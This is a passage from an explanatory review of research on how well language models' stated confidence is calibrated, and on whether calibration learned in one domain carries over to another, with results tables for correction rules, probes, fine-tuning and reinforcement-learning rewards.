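Answering first usually helped in Kale's tests, but Claude became much more overconfident after working on logic puzzles. The English results for mathematics and logic are also harder to interpret because Kale limited replies to 450 tokens, which may have cut off some solutions. A confidence estimate that didn't account for this would have been too high, even if it correctly reflected the model's ability.

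### Why ranking can survive when calibration fails

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) found that models became less accurate as questions became more specialised, but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study tested five models on general knowledge, academic subjects and medical entrance exams, and compared nine ways of scoring confidence. The table shows the P(True) results for the most and least capable models.

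| | General knowledge | Academic subjects | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1: accuracy | 65% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1: AUROC | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 3B: accuracy | 36% | 35% | 20% |
| Ministral 3B: AUROC | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Kapikiran and colleagues describe this as stable calibration, but their measure is AUROC, which depends only on the order of the confidences. The ranking was not perfectly stable either, since GPT-4.1 ranked its answers somewhat worse outside general knowledge and Ministral ranked them better. In these data, ranking doesn't simply get worse as accuracy falls.

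Calibration can collapse while ranking stays exactly the same. Suppose a system gives 100 answers in each of two domains, half with 90% confidence and half with 60%:

| | General questions | Specialised questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right when 90% confident | 45 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Right when 60% confident | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 25% |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Signed gap | 0 | +50 points |
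| ECE | 0 | 0.50 |

In both domains, the system is right 30 percentage points more often when it states 90% confidence than when it states lower confidence. It can therefore still pick out its better answers on specialised questions, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect that even those answers are usually wrong.

Calibration requires more knowledge than ranking. To rank its answers, a system needs some sign of which ones are stronger, such as how easily it recalled a name. To be calibrated, it also needs to know how often answers with that sign are right in the domain. Names it recalls easily may be right nine times in ten in general trivia but four times in ten in pharmacology. A system that has never learned this difference will be as confident in pharmacology as it is in trivia.

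Kale's results fit this account fairly well. GPT-5.4's ECE before answering rose from 0.195 on English trivia to 0.421 on local Marathi questions. Its AUROC fell only from 0.567 to 0.521, but it had not ranked its trivia answers well either. Among the English subjects, GPT-5.4 was best calibrated on trivia, where it was worst at telling which questions it would get right.

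## Whether calibration learned in one domain carries over

A developer with graded answers from one domain can use them to improve a model's calibration by fitting a correction rule that adjusts the model's stated confidences, training a probe that estimates confidence from the model's activations, or training the model itself to state better confidences. All three methods usually help with new questions of the same kind, but users' questions often come from a different domain. The early P(IK) experiments showed that calibration can fail on a new task even when discrimination partly carries over.

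### Correction rules

A tester can recalibrate a model's stated confidences with a formula, without changing the model. The tester collects confidences and outcomes, fits a formula that converts each confidence into the success rate observed at that level, and applies it to every later confidence.

Platt scaling is a common formula of this kind. Yeh and colleagues found that it beat several other classical rules at correcting confidence expressed in ordinary language. It converts a probability *p* to log-odds, multiplies by a number *w*, adds a number *b*, and converts the result back to a probability:

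corrected *p* = *σ*(*w* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds the *w* and *b* that best fit the known outcomes.

In the earlier example, a system always states 80% but is right 95% of the time in domain A and 65% in domain B. If *w* is 1, the rule that corrects B has *b* = −0.77, which is the log-odds of 65% (0.62) minus the log-odds of 80% (1.39). The same rule would turn a stated 95% into 90% and a stated 50% into 32%. Lowering 80% to 65% corrects B but doubles the error in A from 15 points to 30.

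Subtracting a fixed amount from a system's confidence reduces its calibration error in a new domain only if the system is overconfident there by more than half that amount. Overconfidence in both domains is therefore not enough. The models that Yeh and colleagues tested were overconfident on all three datasets, but subtracting their average overconfidence on common misconceptions, 36 points, would leave them 7 points underconfident on reading comprehension and 31 points underconfident on exam questions.

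A rule from another domain can be more accurate than a domain's own rule if the domain's own rule was fitted on few answers. Suppose answers given with 80% confidence are right 65% of the time in the new domain, but the developer has only 25 graded answers from it. The accuracy measured on those answers will differ from the true figure by about 8 points on average. A rule fitted on 2,000 answers from a similar domain, where answers given with 80% confidence are right 68% of the time, would be off by only about 3 points.

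As long as *w* is positive, Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination within a domain.

### Probes on activations

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* tests how far probes transfer. The model reads a question and a request for its confidence, and the researcher records the activations at the last token before the model replies. The researcher compresses these to 128 numbers and uses logistic regression to weight them so that their sum predicts whether the model's answer is right. For a new question, the probe applies the same weights and converts the sum to a probability.

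The study covers five open models with up to 32 billion parameters and three datasets in each of three domains: factual recall, logic and mathematics. On new questions from the same dataset, the probes had a lower ECE than the models' stated confidence, by 0.18 on facts, 0.20 on logic and 0.01 on mathematics. The probes' AUROC was higher by 0.05 to 0.11.

The paper also introduces a "distilled" probe. A first probe learns to judge correctness from activations recorded after the model has answered. A second then learns to predict the first probe's output from activations recorded before the answer. The second probe therefore learns from graded targets such as 70%, which carry more information than right-or-wrong labels. The table gives the ECE of both kinds of probe with 500 training examples, averaged over the five models.

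| Source of training examples | Ordinary probe | Distilled probe |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Other data in the same domain | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| A different domain | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Distillation still helped when the probe was applied to another dataset in the same domain. Across domains, the expected calibration error stayed between 0.55 and 0.63 whether the researcher used 25 examples or 500, and neither kind of probe was consistently better.

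An ECE near 0.6 is worse than having no probe. The researcher balanced the datasets so that between 35% and 65% of the answers were right, so always reporting 50% confidence would give an ECE of at most 0.15. By that standard, even the probes in the first row are useful only for their discrimination.

A shift in the activations could cause such a failure. Suppose a probe's weighted sums run from −2 to 2 on factual questions, which gives confidences from 12% to 88%. If mathematics questions raise every sum by 4, the probe will give confidences from 88% to nearly 100%, whatever the model's accuracy. It might still give higher confidence to the questions the model answers correctly than to those it gets wrong, but ECE doesn't measure this.

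*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) applies a similar method to agents. Its calibrator summarises the token probabilities from an agent's run as 48 features, such as how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, and how many steps the agent takes. Logistic regression then converts the features to a probability of success. On HLE, a very hard exam, the better of two versions had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.656 for the agents' stated confidence. But AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so the calibrator mostly corrected the general level of confidence.

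Zhang and colleagues report that a trained calibrator works on other tasks without retraining. On GAIA, a set of open-ended tasks outside its training data, a version trained on several datasets had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared. Transfer should be easier between similar tasks, since some features mean different things in different tasks. For example, taking thirty steps may be a sign of trouble when an agent is looking up one fact, but normal when it is researching a long question.

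### Training a model to state its confidence

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans fine-tuned a language model to state its confidence as a number. They calculated one target confidence for each type of question, so a model could meet the targets by recognising the type, without predicting which individual questions it would get wrong.

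Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, gave each question its own target. They worked with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and prepared the training data in four steps:

- The model answered each question ten times, and the researchers calculated its consistency, the share of replies that matched the most common answer.
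- They replaced the consistency with the accuracy observed at that level. On exam questions, for example, eight matching answers out of ten might mean an accuracy of only 35%.
- They added up to 5 points of random noise in either direction, so that the model wouldn't learn to use only a few values.
- They fine-tuned the model to give its most common answer together with this confidence.

After training, the model can state a confidence in a single reply. The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini on new questions from the three datasets used for training.

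| Trained on | Exam questions | School mathematics | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ECE** | | | |
| Nothing | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Exam questions | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| School mathematics | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Trivia | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| **AUROC** | | | |
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Exam questions | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
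| Trivia | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| All three | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The ECE figures overstate how much the training achieved. The researchers had removed many of the questions that the model always answered the same way, which left it with 21% accuracy in mathematics, 30% on exam questions and 49% on trivia. Before training, it mostly stated confidences between 85% and 95%. It could have removed nearly all of its calibration error in mathematics by learning to state about 21% confidence on every question. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the model learned something about individual questions, especially as its accuracy hardly changed when it was trained and tested on the same dataset.

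Training on any one dataset reduced the ECE on the other two, but lowering confidence across the board would do the same for a model that was overconfident on all three. AUROC improved less from training on other datasets, and on trivia it fell from 0.75 to 0.71 after training on mathematics. After training on trivia, the model's accuracy in mathematics had dropped to 6%, which accounts for some of the remaining calibration error there.

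GPT-4.1-mini was better calibrated on trivia after training on exam questions (ECE 0.04) than after training on trivia (0.08). The same was true of Llama (0.08 and 0.11). This may be because the exam set covers 14 fields and supplied 2,000 training questions, while trivia supplied 800. Chance may also have played a part for GPT-4.1-mini, because even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of roughly 0.04 on the 559 trivia test questions.

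Steyvers and colleagues also tried training without an answer key, using the raw consistency as the target. AUROC was about the same, but the ECE was much higher: 0.31 instead of 0.05 on exam questions, 0.37 instead of 0.04 in mathematics and 0.23 instead of 0.08 on trivia. So the model could learn which answers were more likely to be right from its own consistency, but it needed the answer key to learn how likely they were. Training with the answer key builds a correction to raw consistency into the model, and that correction depends on the domain. In the full datasets, before the researchers removed any questions, raw consistency had an ECE of 0.29 on exam questions but only 0.08 on trivia.

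### New subjects and a different way of asking

The researchers also trained models to compare two questions and choose the one they were more likely to answer correctly. The target was the question with the higher consistency. The next table shows how three kinds of training affected GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence on datasets it had not trained on.

| | Before | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
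|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ECE** | | | | |
| Common misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Medicine | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Law | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| **AUROC** | | | | |
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training to state confidence improved calibration in medicine and law but worsened it on common misconceptions. Llama's ECE on the misconceptions rose from 0.08 to 0.18. GPT-4.1-mini got 81% of these questions right before training, far more than in any of the training sets. It had probably learned to state confidence that was too low for such easy questions, as in the example of domains A and B. Its AUROC on these questions still improved.

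Training models to compare questions did not improve their stated confidence overall, and training them to state confidence did not improve their comparisons. The researchers tested comparisons on pairs in which the model answered exactly one question correctly, and measured how often it had picked that question. On average over the three new datasets, training to state confidence left this figure unchanged, while training to compare raised it by five points. Comparison training also carried over better when it covered several subjects. Models trained on only one of the three datasets became little or no better at comparing questions from the other two.

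Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns separate routines for stating confidence and for making comparisons. This counts against the idea that training only teaches a model to report a single sense of certainty it already has. Training on both tasks gave the best results for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama, it improved stated confidence but led to slightly worse comparisons than training on comparisons alone.

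### Rewards for accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The usual reward for mathematics or code is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so stated confidence has no effect on it. RLCR, a method by Mehul Damani and colleagues, subtracts a Brier penalty. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, give the formula as

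reward = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²

where *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. A right answer earns 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.19 at 10%. A wrong one costs 0.81 at 90% and only 0.01 at 10%.

Because the Brier score is strictly proper, the model does best by stating its true chance of being right, *p*. Its average reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so answering correctly more often also raises its reward. The correctness term *a* is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under RLCR, the reward for that answer is zero.

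Fan and colleagues object that a single reward for a written number doesn't indicate whether the number should have been higher or lower. They also found that models trained this way use only a handful of different confidence values. In their method, CREDO, the model answers, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and then must choose between two special tokens that mean high and low. Its confidence is the probability of "high" divided by the combined probability of both tokens. Training can adjust this confidence directly because it is calculated from the token probabilities. The target is halfway between the result of the attempt and the model's success rate over eight attempts at the same problem.

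The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on either mathematics or code and tested it on both. One of the training methods was DCPO, which rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

| | Mathematics, trained on mathematics | Mathematics, trained on code | Code, trained on code | Code, trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 0.199 | 0.335 | 0.182 | 0.315 |
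| DCPO | 0.217 | 0.205 | 0.153 | 0.330 |
| RLCR | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.075 | 0.228 |
| CREDO | 0.103 | 0.117 | 0.064 | 0.138 |

CREDO did best in every column, though its error on code doubled when it was trained on mathematics. DCPO, trained on mathematics, was no better calibrated on code than a model given no reward for calibration.

RLCR's calibration transferred well from code to mathematics but badly from mathematics to code. Success rates may explain the difference. The model trained on mathematics correctly answered 82% of new problems similar to its training problems, but 50% of those in the code tests. The model trained on code scored 45% on new problems similar to its training problems and 52% on the mathematics tests, so the level of confidence it had learned still roughly matched its accuracy. Discrimination was much more stable: RLCR's AUROC on code was 0.792 after training on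 mathematics, compared with 0.815 after training on code. Even so, the mathematics-trained model's Brier score on code was 0.229, worse than the 0.208 it would have had by always stating its accuracy on each test set.

### A companion network

In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) leave the reward unchanged and train a small separate network called CoCal. This four-layer probe reads the model's activations after each answer. It learns from the answers the model gives throughout reinforcement learning, including the early stages, when mistakes are more common.

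The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the companion on mathematics, then tested them on five sets of factual questions. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the same number of answers, sampled after reinforcement learning had finished. Each probe came in two versions. The ECE figures below are for the version that used the model's success rate on a question as the target for right answers, and the AUROC figures are for the version trained only on whether answers were right or wrong.

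| | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Facts: ECE | Facts: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.105 | 0.857 | 0.354 | 0.666 |
| DCPO | 0.139 | 0.831 | 0.483 | 0.624 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.129 | 0.904 | 0.322 | 0.739 |
| Probe trained afterwards | 0.120 | 0.872 | 0.176 | 0.667 |
| CoCal | 0.103 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0.726 |

CoCal's calibration carried over to the factual sets better than its discrimination did, the opposite of the usual pattern. A method could get a low ECE without knowing much about individual questions, since a constant confidence of 31%, the model's average accuracy on these sets, would have had an average ECE of 0.118. But the companion was never given that average, and the other methods didn't come close to it. On WebQuestions, the only factual set where the model got more than half right, CoCal was instead 13 points underconfident, while RLCR was 34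 points overconfident.

CoCal's success is hard to reconcile with the failure of other probes to transfer between facts, logic and mathematics. CoCal read activations after the answer and learned from about 40,000 problems, while those probes read activations before the answer and learned from at most 500 examples. Learning from early mistakes can't fully explain CoCal's success, because the probe trained afterwards also transferred fairly well. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

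The two papers also don't show whether CREDO or CoCal transfers better, because Fan and colleagues tested transfer between mathematics and code, while Ni and colleagues tested it from mathematics to facts. Both methods need access to the model's internal numbers, so ordinary users of a closed model can't use either. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that CoCal also doesn't change the model's own stated confidence.

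A probe may also need to work on a new version of the model. When Ni and colleagues trained the companion on data up to one stage of reinforcement learning and applied it to the model from another stage, its AUROC stayed between 0.869 and 0.893. It was less reliable on later versions of a model trained with RLCR, probably because that model writes extra reasoning about its confidence, which changes its activations.

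### When transfer works

Ranking answers requires only a sign of which ones are more likely to be right, but calibration also depends on how often answers with that sign are right. A model or a rule learns these success rates from graded answers, and they carry over to a new domain only if answers with the same sign are right about as often there. This is why a model can learn to be less confident on hard exam questions, apply that habit successfully to trivia, and then be too cautious on easy questions about misconceptions.

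Training on several domains helps if they differ in difficulty, because lowering confidence by the same amount everywhere won't fit them all. A developer can also check for the worst mismatches with a small sample from the new domain. If answers given at 80% confidence are right only 65% of the time in that domain, a sample of fifty such answers will show accuracy above 80% only about one time in a hundred. Fifty answers are too few to fit a precise rule, but they are usually enough to show whether a large correction learned in another domain moves confidence in the right direction.

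### Scores after training as evidence of self-knowledge

If a model has never received feedback on its confidence, good calibration suggests that it has some information about how well it performs. After training on graded answers, good calibration may show only that the model has learned its average success rate in each subject, or something similar, from the grades. This could explain why GPT-4.1-mini's expected calibration error (ECE) in mathematics fell from 0.75 to 0.04.

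Better discrimination after training is stronger evidence, but the model may have learned which questions are hard for language models in general. Neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues trained a second model on the first model's targets, so their results can't rule out this explanation. When Xiao and colleagues used this control on exam questions, they found little or no advantage for self-prediction.

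Training can also bring out information that a model already had but didn't report. The experiment without an answer key is some evidence of this, because the model's AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.53 to 0.79 after it was trained only on how consistent its own answers were. A stricter test would train a model to state its confidence in mathematics, then change its knowledge of history through further training that never mentions confidence. If its confidence fell on the history questions it could no longer answer and rose on those it had just learned to answer, the records used in the confidence training couldn't explain the change.
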